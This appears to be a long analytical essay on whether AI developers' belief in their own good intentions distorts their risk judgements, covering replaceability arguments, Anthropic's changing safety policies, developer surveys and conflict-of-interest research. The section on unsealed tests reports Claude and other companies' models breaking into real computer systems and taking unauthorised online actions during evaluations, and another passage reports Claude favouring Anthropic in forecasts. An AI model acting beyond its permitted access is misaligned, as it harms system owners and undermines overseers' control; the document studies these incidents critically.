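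The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist offered a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks the research shouldn't happen but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same. But he also thinks people who judge acts by their consequences will find the excuse hard to answer, because, as Kagan (2011) writes in *Do I Make a Difference?*, they can condemn an act only if it makes things worse.

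Glover answers by counting the consequences the scientist has left out. If the scientist refuses the job, he can do something more useful, make the work less respectable among his colleagues, and campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts and plans to slow the project from inside, he will have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover admits that these side effects won't always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a family to feed and no other offers might be right to take the job.

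### Is it coming anyway?

The excuse that a technology is "going to happen anyway" doesn't address when it will happen. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Google's leaders declined to pool their computing power for one giant model after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China would have received a billion dollars for such a vague idea. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had pushed to make GPT-3 as big as possible, while some colleagues wanted to go more gradually. If Hao is right, people who thought the technology was inevitable helped make it arrive sooner.

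Her account doesn't show how long the delay would have been. Google's own researchers had published the underlying design in 2017, and another company might have scaled it up within a few years. The premise that someone else will build it anyway is much stronger today because several rich companies are training such models, though they are doing so partly because earlier developers acted on that premise. Someone joining now can use it as a reason more easily than the people who started the race could.

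Many of the people racing to build more powerful AI say they would like the race to slow down. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. Most then went back to building more powerful AI. Thompson imagines some later species concluding that they were "poisoned by the conviction that they had no choice".

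A fairer reading is that each developer thinks stopping alone would achieve little, which could be true even if all of them could stop together. The first premise then describes a failure to coordinate. Anyone who relies on that premise should also support rules that bind every developer, which would remove the need for the excuse.

### Would we really be more careful?

A company has to compare itself with whoever would replace it, not with the most reckless developer it can imagine. If Anthropic closed, some of its customers and staff would go to OpenAI or Google, and some of its researchers might go to universities or governments.

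People founding a company can hardly know in advance how careful it will be, and if five companies all believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. In November 2015, according to emails published by OpenAI, Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Yet Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they didn't trust it on safety, though Hao thinks the split was also about power. OpenAI's founders had earlier distrusted Google. Each new company could have been right about the last one, but each also added a competitor.

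Even unbiased founders would face a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. Suppose ten groups are each deciding whether to start a company, and a new company would make things slightly worse. Each group judges honestly but has a 20% chance of concluding that its company would help. If their mistakes are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one group will go ahead. That group will tend to be the one that most overrated its effect, so founders should be suspicious if similarly informed people have considered the same opportunity and declined it.

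A company's record gives outsiders better evidence than its intentions do. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The latest version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

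Anthropic has used much the same reasoning to join the AI race and then to loosen a limit it had set for itself. These uses conflict, because the case for joining is that Anthropic will be more careful than its rivals, while the case for loosening the limit is that it can't risk being too much more careful than they are. If it is only slightly more careful, it matters less whether Anthropic or a rival leads.

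The change may still have been wise, because a promise that one company can't keep protects nobody. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for breaking its commitment openly, but objects that it now relies on "reasonable-to-us arguments" that the benefits exceed the risks. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and says that outsiders should ideally judge.

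### Does being at the front help more than it hurts?

Anthropic gave several reasons in 2023 for doing safety research on the most capable models. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will need convincing evidence of it, and Anthropic expected that this evidence could come only from large models.

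These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models. They are weaker reasons for starting another company that sells them, since governments could require existing companies to give outsiders access. But in 2023 few outsiders had that access, and a company that trains its own models doesn't need anyone's permission to study them.

Askell and colleagues describe commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission, because revenue pays for research and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. That may be true, but people at Anthropic can then use it to count almost any sale as a gain for safety. They could check whether a sale helped by asking how much of the revenue went to safety research, and whether that research made models safer or mainly more useful. Training models on human ratings made them both safer and more useful. Critics say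 it helped turn language models into products, while Anthropic maintains that it was real safety research.

A company's influence on regulation is just as hard to judge. In 2024, Anthropic pressed California to weaken parts of SB 1047, an AI safety bill, then said the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. A year later, Anthropic endorsed a narrower bill, SB 53, which became law. Supporters can credit the company with helping to pass a law, while critics can blame it for resisting a stronger one.

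The fourth premise concerns the race. Anthropic recognised that safety-minded research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but held back its release, and said it generally didn't publish work on making AI more capable. But in April 2023, a month after explaining this, it was telling investors that it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, according to TechCrunch.

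In online debates about Anthropic's record, critics argue that its founders had already done the most damage at OpenAI, where their success with GPT-3 prompted other companies to build larger models. Some defenders concede that GPT-3 sped up AI development but think having risk-aware companies in the lead is worth it. Others say that a slower start would have let cheap computing power accumulate, making a later leap more sudden. These disagreements are hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

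A company might reply that its own effect on the race is too small to matter. Glover counters this kind of argument with a story in which a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. Feeling guilty, they return a week later and each take one bean from every plate. No villager could notice any one bandit's theft, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total. If ten AI companies each bring a dangerous system forward by five weeks, together they take away nearly a year of time to prepare.

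### Why the estimate has to be unbiased

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the second premise. Suppose that without a new company, AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the company joins, it has a one in four chance of building the decisive system, in which case it expects to cut the risk to 12%. But joining also speeds up the race, which adds one percentage point to the risk whoever wins.

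| | What the company believes | If it overrates its own care |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the company builds the decisive system | 12% | 18% |
| Average reduction from its care | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| Increase from a faster race | 1 point | 1 point |
| Overall risk if it joins | 19% | 20.5% |

The company breaks even if its care cuts the risk from 20% to 16%. If the risk stays above 16%, the company makes the world more dangerous by joining, even if it really is the most careful developer. Its founders could be honest about the 20% and still make the wrong decision, because what they most need to know is how much their own care would reduce the risk. They are least fit to judge this, since people tend to give themselves extra credit for good intentions.

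A biased person can still reach a true conclusion. If the person likely to take their place is much worse, founders could overrate themselves considerably and still do good by joining. People who refuse to take part may be biased too, since refusing lets them avoid personal involvement in any harm. Glover discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners and offer to release nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Glover thinks a visitor who refuses for the sake of his own integrity is giving himself too much importance. He adds that one can admire the character of someone who refuses and still think the decision wrong.

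Unlike the visitor, an AI company doesn't know exactly what will happen either way. Its case is stronger if it says in advance what would change its mind and lets outsiders decide whether that has happened. Anthropic partly did this in 2023, when it wrote that if AI safety turned out to be unsolvable, its role would be to sound the alarm so that the world could prevent dangerous AI from being built. It also warned that the signs might be "sudden and hard to spot". People who have spent years at the company may be slow to see them.

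Askell and colleagues accept that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously, and that many reasonable people disagree with Anthropic's strategy. They say the company takes "full responsibility" for its actions regardless. This is the right way to use the replaceability argument. It can justify a choice among bad options, but it gives a company no reason to skip a check. If a company justifies its existence by its greater care, each check it refuses weakens that justification.

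### Engineers, investors and many hands

Individuals can also argue that their work would happen without them. An engineer can say that Anthropic would hire someone else, and an early investor has said that the company would have raised just as much without him. Each may be right. But if everyone who helps is replaceable, nobody seems to be responsible for the company's existence. The bandits in Jonathan Glover's thought experiment reason in a similar way. Each steals only one bean from each villager and concludes that he has harmed no one, though together they take all the villagers' food.

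When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), a paper in the journal *AI and Society*, applies it to AI developers, who are central to the business but have little standing in its moral decisions. The paper draws on Arthur Applbaum's work on adversary roles. A defence lawyer, for example, may do things for a client that would otherwise be wrong, because a prosecutor opposes her and a judge keeps both sides within the rules. AI companies also compete with one another, but their competition doesn't make anyone safer unless something like a judge keeps them within rules too.

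Studies reviewed in *Excuses, excuses* suggest that many developers feel responsible for more than their assigned tasks but lack a strong professional community that could examine their choices. An engineer who wonders whether she is making excuses will therefore mostly have to ask her colleagues, who work for the same company and have accepted the same argument.

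## Do AI developers' good intentions weaken their risk assessments?

No published study seems to have measured both AI developers' views of their own morality and how accurately they judge the dangers of what they build. In *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), many developers reported feeling highly responsible for the ethical effects of their software, but the researchers didn't ask them to judge a risk. Developers who feel responsible could be unusually careful, or they could be unusually confident that they already take enough care.

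*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) presents a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, including safety researchers, academics and people in industry. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The survey covered their beliefs about the dangers and the arguments that changed their minds, but not how they saw their own motives.

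In their review of biases that might affect AI developers, Davies and Roy-Stang offer hypotheses rather than data. One bias is the illusion of control, in which people overestimate how much control they have. It seems to get worse under stress and competition, so developers racing a rival might overestimate how predictable their models are and test them too little. Another is the ostrich effect, in which people avoid bad news, such as signs that their own project is unsafe. Developers could also be overconfident and fail to plan for outcomes they consider unlikely. The evidence for these biases comes from other people, such as financial traders, and none of the biases requires good intentions.

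### How developers rank risks

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying how developers weigh risks in their own work. The researchers interviewed 35 people at IBM who build AI agents, systems that use software tools and act with little supervision. Each developer rated how relevant various risks were to their product, then ranked five randomly chosen relevant risks and explained the order.

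The developers mostly ranked risks by their effect on the product and paid less attention to wider harms, such as job losses. Fourteen prioritized risks that would make the agent perform badly, and 13 prioritized risks that would deter users. Twenty-two said that safeguards added to engineering costs, and 12 said that safeguards could make the agent perform worse.

Fifteen also said they had limited responsibility for some risks, for instance because another team had built the component. One said that if an agent's behaviour couldn't be reproduced, "it's basically the organization's responsibility". Bandura would call this displacement of responsibility, although a developer who can't change another team's code may be right that their responsibility is limited.

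One developer worried less about made-up commands, saying that agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models". That could be complacency or a fair summary of the team's experience. But some developers gave higher priority to risks that nobody knew how to fix, the opposite of what the ostrich effect would predict.

Costs, deadlines and divided responsibility are enough to explain these answers, even if good intentions played no part. A ranking shows what people want to fix first, not how likely they think each harm is. All 35 participants worked for one company and had already tried to reduce some risk, so they may be more careful than most developers. They were also building products such as customer support agents, not training frontier models.

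For *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. On average, respondents ranked pay highest of six listed factors and ethical concerns lowest. They also said how much it would worry them if their work served the military, invaded people's privacy or did other harm. Abdalla and colleagues coded 18% of respondents as morally disengaged based on their explanations. Respondents commonly argued that someone else would take the job anyway, and one added that the replacement would "put out infinitely worse stuff".

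The coders had to infer what students were thinking. One student, who wrote of having nothing to hide, saw no harm in companies collecting data on millions of people. Someone who sincerely believes that may have no guilt to ease. Many of the others gave needing money or experience as their excuse, rather than a noble purpose. The survey therefore provides little evidence about people who join an AI company to prevent a disaster.

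Perhaps more important, the paper also found that 22% of the students were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, but only 1% thought such strong concern was typical in their field. If developers misjudge their colleagues in the same way, each may keep quiet about a danger that many of them have noticed. Their silence would weaken a company's checks without changing anyone's risk estimate.

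### Do insiders give lower estimates?

People at safety-minded companies often give high estimates of the danger of AI in general, which suggests that meaning well does not make developers underrate it. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The 1,321 who answered one question about AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

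In September 2026, Evan Hubinger estimated a chance above 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade. His estimate is higher than the typical researcher's answer, even though it covers a narrower outcome and a shorter time. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote that among AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

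Worried people may be more likely to join Anthropic, so this doesn't show how working there affects anyone's judgement. This kind of selection can make a large difference. People at a public event at Harvard answered a similar question about AI before the event began, and their average estimate was 50.5%, probably in part because worried people were more likely to attend.

A high risk estimate is also less of an admission than it seems, because a company that presents itself as careful can gain from it. The more dangerous AI is, the more valuable a careful developer seems. A developer can also give a high estimate while having great faith in its own care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risks depend on the choices of those who build and govern it, and that with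 the right choices "we can make them very small". He may be right that careful choices matter a great deal, but a developer with an illusion of control would make the same argument.

Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* reports that AI experts at universities are much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies will use AI responsibly. In the same research, 55% of experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence that American companies would develop or use AI responsibly, according to eWeek. People in industry may be judging themselves too favourably. They may also know more about what companies do, and experts who distrusted the companies may have chosen universities instead.

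Experts as a whole also expect more good from AI than the public does. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 84% of experts and 44% of the public expect it to benefit medical care. Finucane and colleagues found that seeing large benefits can make people judge a technology less risky, but experts may expect more benefit simply because they know more about what AI can do in medicine.

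None of this suggests that developers generally deny the danger. If good intentions distort their decisions, they are more likely to affect how much risk developers accept, how thoroughly they test and how they respond to outside checks.

### Companies that judge themselves

Frontier AI companies largely decide for themselves which capabilities count as dangerous, test their own models for them, and judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level. They may then write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) argues that this invites motivated reasoning, because developers may set out to demonstrate that their system is safe instead of asking whether it is. This pressure comes from the task itself, so it would affect cynical developers as well as idealistic ones. The argument is based on research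 on people other than AI developers, and the paper does not measure how often safety cases turn out to be wrong.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that the company's models were "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company had failed to notice. A misaligned model pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Since its previous report, Anthropic had changed its risk thresholds for AI that automates AI research and AI that helps people develop new biological or chemical weapons.

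There can be honest reasons to change a threshold. The engineer from the drug-pump example might discover that her company's 1% limit counted harmless faults as serious ones. But she could give the same reason if she only wanted to launch. One way to tell is to apply the new threshold to earlier products too. A real correction should sometimes fail a product that passed under the old rule, whereas a change made as an excuse will mostly help the product waiting to launch.

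Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment, but *Value Leakage* (2026) gives a reason not to treat that review as independent. It asked AI models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, varying the company that the question mentioned investing in. All three Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, by 2.3%, 3.2% and 6.5%. Two OpenAI models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and a Google model was slightly more pessimistic when the question mentioned Google. This doesn't show that Claude reviewed the risk assessment too leniently, because forecasting a crash is a different task from reviewing a safety argument.

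METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, provides better evidence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR questioned the methods of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. That makes a large error in the company's estimate less likely, at least for the models it had then.

A company can also judge itself against a standard that outsiders helped to set. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of getting around its safeguards on biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws. It met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The company set the goal, ran the comparison and declared success, but it couldn't choose what the outsiders would find. Its team could still have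 overrated its own discoveries, because the plan was to compare how "substantial" the two sets of findings were. Using judges who didn't know which side had found each flaw would prevent this.

### Why safety frameworks change

The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed ways Anthropic had fallen short of its stated values, including its decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause. He also complained that Anthropic had added a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how it uses its models internally. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that both changes were necessary for flexibility.

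Competition best explains the dropped promise, and it is the reason Anthropic gave. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The two companies have very different reputations for caution, so unusual confidence in one's own goodness isn't needed to explain either change. But that confidence could make competition easier to accept as a reason. People who think they are more careful than their competitors will see a pause as handing the lead to someone worse, and may feel that relaxing the rule protects the public.

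Anthropic could also have learned something since 2023. For example, it might have expected rivals or governments to adopt similar limits and found that they hadn't. But a company that revises its rules in response to what it learns should sometimes make them stricter, including when that doesn't suit its business.

In October, Anthropic said it would write a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

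Holding back a product can be expensive, so the pause is evidence against the view that companies always put money before safety. That evidence gets stronger the longer the pause lasts and the more that rivals release in the meantime. But the pause applies to general release, and the company can end it whenever it judges that its safeguards are adequate. People who trust themselves to be careful may find such a pause easier to accept than a rule that somebody else enforces.

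Researchers could compare when different companies change their safety rules. If competition is responsible, companies should loosen their rules soon after a rival releases a stronger model. If companies are learning, they should loosen or tighten their rules after new evidence about the dangers appears. The influence of good intentions would be harder to detect this way, because well-meaning people would probably cite competition or new evidence as their reason.

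### The tests that were not sealed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration in tests built by an outside partner had connected the models to the open internet, even though their instructions described a simulation without internet access.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for such cases. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company came across transcripts of other tests with internet access that the scan had missed, and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and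 found nothing else as serious.

This resembles the case of the drug-pump engineer who reads her results fairly but is still wrong because her simulator is faulty. The first scan also depended on knowing which tests could reach the internet, and a mistake about that had caused the break-ins. Anthropic found the missing transcripts only because it was preparing to show its work to someone else.

An ordinary technical error is enough to explain all this. Nolan reports that OpenAI's models also took unauthorised real-world actions during tests, and CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026) describe similar break-ins by models from Meta and Google. Companies with very different ideas of their mission had much the same problem.

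Good intentions may have played a small part in the incomplete search. Anthropic says it relied on an automated search partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Speed mattered because the owners of the affected systems needed to know. People seem to have checked less thoroughly because they were trying to do the right thing, and their estimates of the danger seem to have had little to do with it.

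The company's explanations are more worrying. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic blamed the incidents on the misconfiguration and played down the idea that its models had "misaligned goals", according to Mowshowitz. The misconfiguration explains why the models could reach real systems, but not why they broke into them.

Another incident further weakened the explanation, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions online. Merck's naproxen theory similarly failed once a trial compared Vioxx with a placebo.

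By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming both poor operational security and two faults in its models, one of which was motivated reasoning (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Whoever wrote the letter to Congress may also have been engaging in motivated reasoning, or may just have been protecting the company's reputation. Either way, Anthropic corrected itself within months, whereas tobacco companies kept up their denials for decades.

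### Those who leave and those who stay

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan reports that he thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

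If Coxon is right, people at OpenAI underestimate the danger, while people at Anthropic see it clearly but accept too much of it because they trust themselves. He is only one witness, but he had worked at both companies. Marks, who still works at Anthropic, confirmed part of his account, saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure as well as fear of "less responsible" competitors. When both motives lead to the same decision, even the person making it may not know which mattered more.

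David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

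The most detailed insider account of motivated reasoning at AI companies is *What just happened?*, a forum post by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021. It describes "extremely motivated reasoning" about what would have happened without the companies' safety work. For example, a colleague persuaded several safety-minded researchers to work on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, by arguing that models able to look things up would be more honest. WebGPT became a direct forerunner of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into the AI race.

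Another example is the "overhang" argument. If computing power keeps getting cheaper while nobody builds larger models, AI could improve suddenly and dangerously when someone finally does, so it might be safer to make progress now. The writer objects that people used this argument for whichever kind of progress they already wanted to work on, and assumed that something else would slow AI down later. If people use it to justify advancing computing power, algorithms and investment alike, nothing remains to slow AI down.

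This fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, because nobody can observe the alternative history that would prove such an argument wrong. A strategist can always imagine a worse world in which the company did nothing, while repeated failed trials limit what an engineer can explain away. The writer also admits that fear of alienating OpenAI once led them to downvote a post criticising the safety community's silence about AI companies. People rarely invent embarrassing stories about themselves, so this is fairly good evidence that some insiders resisted criticism.

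However, the writer is judging these arguments after seeing how ChatGPT turned out. Some of the researchers may have reasoned carefully from what they knew and been unlucky. The writer doesn't claim to be sure that speeding up AI has been bad, and considers safety researchers more earnest about their effect on the world than any other group of their size. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers the post criticises, has defended the work on training models with human ratings and doubts that it mattered much to ChatGPT's success.

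Amodei replies to his critics that Anthropic can do more good by leading the field. He calls this the "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts safer practices and rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. He accepts that leading also speeds up AI development, and that the company has made many mistakes. He writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". People inside the company would have to make that judgement, and by then they would have had reasons to avoid it for years.

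In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed things that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for AI regulation and its strict safeguards against biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, he wrote that they "far outweigh the list you've made". Amodei's list isn't evidence of moral licensing, although it sounds like moral credits, because he drew it up after the decisions that Calvin criticised. Calvin had asked what kind of company Anthropic was, and its record is a reasonable answer to that question, but it does little to show whether a particular decision was too risky.

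Neither the employees who leave nor those who stay are a fair sample of opinion within a company. People who resign in public are usually those who disagree most, and they can speak more freely afterwards. Those who stay have mostly found the company's reasons convincing, and may own shares in it. Departures can also make the remaining staff more confident on average without changing anyone's mind. If 30 of 100 employees doubt that their company makes the world safer, and 20 of the doubters leave, the share of doubters falls from 30% to 12.5%. An outsider might mistake this for growing self-deception. Bengio's advice would have the same effect if many people followed it, although it could also slow the company down and give the public better-informed critics.

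Each side also accuses the other of bias. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, includes the claim that researchers deny the danger because it is unsettling, and one speaker's theory that fear of AI comes from clever men worried about losing their status. Either could be true of some people, but such accusations don't show whose estimates are more accurate.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

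Researchers could test this by having company staff and outside evaluators assess the same models, then comparing both groups' assessments with what happens. Several companies would each supply a model close to release. Their staff and the outside evaluators would receive identical test results and transcripts with the names removed. A random half of each group would then learn which company made each model. Everyone would work alone and write down their answers before seeing anyone else's.

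Participants estimate the chance of specific events within six months, such as a user getting past the safeguards on biological weapons or the model breaking into a real system. They also say how much risk they would accept, how many more tests they would run, and whether they would let an outsider delay the release. These questions cover all four ways the drug-pump launch could go wrong. Beforehand, participants report how moral they consider themselves and their employer, and whether they own shares in the company.

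| Explanation | What the results should look like |
|---|---|
| Belief in one's own goodness | Staff rate their own company's model as safer only when they know whose it is, especially those with a high moral opinion of themselves or their employer |
| Money | The same gap appears, but it depends on how many shares people own |
| Better information | Staff give lower estimates than outsiders, and later events prove them more accurate |
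| Different starting beliefs | Staff and outsiders disagree just as much when the names are hidden |
| Competition | Estimates stay the same, but people accept more risk after reading that a rival is about to launch |

Employees' moral opinions of their company could be correlated with how much of its stock they own, since people who believe in a company may keep their shares. To test moral licensing separately, researchers could remind a random half of the staff of the company's past sacrifices for safety. To test the effect of competition, they could randomly choose which staff read about a rival's launch.

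Scoring the estimates would take many predictions. Suppose staff put the average chance of each event at 5%, outsiders put it at 20%, and three out of 20 events happen. That rate is closer to the outsiders' estimate, but three or more events would happen about 8% of the time even if the staff were right. If 15 out of 100 happened, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap from the staff's estimate. The researchers would need even more predictions if one fault could cause several of the events.

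An outsider who predicts a break-in will also score badly if the company responds to the warning by fixing the flaw. The researchers could avoid this by keeping an unchanged copy of each model in a secure environment and having a separate team attack it after everyone has made their predictions. Staff might also recognise their own model from the way it writes, so the researchers should ask them to guess who made each model and check whether they do better than chance.

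The experiment would test the judgements that companies make before each release. Nobody can score predictions of human extinction this way, though, and someone could be accurate about break-ins but wrong about rarer and larger dangers. Anthropic could try a small version now, because Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. They could write down their estimates before reading the company's own.

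## Which institutional checks have been shown to reduce this kind of bias?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on these checks at an AI company, so the evidence comes from other fields, such as lawsuits, heart research and factory pollution. Most of it concerns people with a financial conflict of interest. Some checks should also work on people who mean well, because if somebody else makes the decision, the source of the first person's bias hardly matters. But a check that relies on people noticing their own bias may have little effect on those who trust their own motives.

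### Reminding people of their principles

In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published an experiment suggesting that moral reminders reduce cheating. People solved puzzles and reported their own scores, so they could cheat for money. Those who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments reported solving 1.45 fewer puzzles than those who had recalled ten books they read at school (*d* = 0.48).

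For the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, by Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 25 laboratories repeated the experiment with 5,786 people. In the main analysis, which covered 19 of the laboratories, people who recalled the Ten Commandments reported solving 0.11 more puzzles than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

More specific reminders may work better. Burbano and Chiles reduced false reports by asking workers to pledge honesty about the job they were doing. An engineer who reads a general statement about integrity before a launch meeting will probably agree with it without connecting it to her test results.

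### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Doctors, financial advisers and researchers often have to disclose their conflicts of interest so that others can allow for bias in what they say. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosure can make advice worse.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the details. Some students estimated the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. Other students examined the jars closely and advised the estimators. The experimenters paid some advisers for accurate estimates and others for high ones. They told only some of the estimators that their adviser gained from a high estimate.

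| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value suggested by adviser | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Amount above adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by $4. Estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the advice they received, so they ended up less accurate than if they had heard nothing about the conflict.

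The experiment had a flaw: students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments, including one with house prices, which people judged more accurately. Disclosure again led to more inflated advice, and estimators again failed to discount it enough.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers feel morally licensed to exaggerate once they have warned the listener. This differs from the usual licensing experiment because the adviser may think the listener is now responsible for being careful, which is closer to moral disengagement. Advisers may also exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, which requires no moral feeling.

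Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found in *Nothing to Declare* that disclosure works much better when people can avoid a conflict of interest. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised could see only a small corner of it. In the first experiment, advisers couldn't avoid being paid for high estimates. Their advice averaged 29 dots too high when the conflict stayed secret and 92 too high when they had to disclose it.

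In the second experiment, advisers could avoid a conflict of interest by choosing to be paid for accuracy. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflict, compared with 33% of those who would have to disclose it. Average advice was 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 too high with it. With disclosure, 35% of the people receiving advice got the answer right, compared with 14% without it. A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, also found that fewer accepted the conflict when they had to disclose it.

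A doctor can avoid a conflict of interest by refusing a drug company's dinner, but an engineer can't easily stop wanting her own software to succeed. For someone who believes in a mission, the conflict is therefore more like the one in the first experiment, where disclosure backfired.

The effect of disclosure also seems to depend on professional norms. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that when people played the role of advisers, disclosing a conflict of interest tended to increase bias in financial advice, where they expected self-interest, and reduce it in medical advice, where they expected the patient to come first. Among real financial and medical advisers, disclosure typically reduced bias. Disclosure may therefore help an engineer in a profession where people are expected to put patients first, but increase bias in a company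 where people expect everyone to promote their own product.

Even honest disclosure of a conflict of interest can pressure people to follow the advice. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which a man on a ferry offered passengers $5 for completing a survey, or a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he recommended the lottery, 20% chose it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they did, 42% chose it, although they trusted him less. Many didn't want to deny him the bonus or imply that he was biased. In another experiment, 84% of people followed bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict personally, but only 52% did when they learned of it from someone else.

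Sah and colleagues applied this lesson by having the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, write to patients before their appointments about their doctors' financial ties to industry. In a trial with about 1,900 patients, 57% of those sent a letter knew about the ties afterwards, but they trusted their doctors no less than other patients did.

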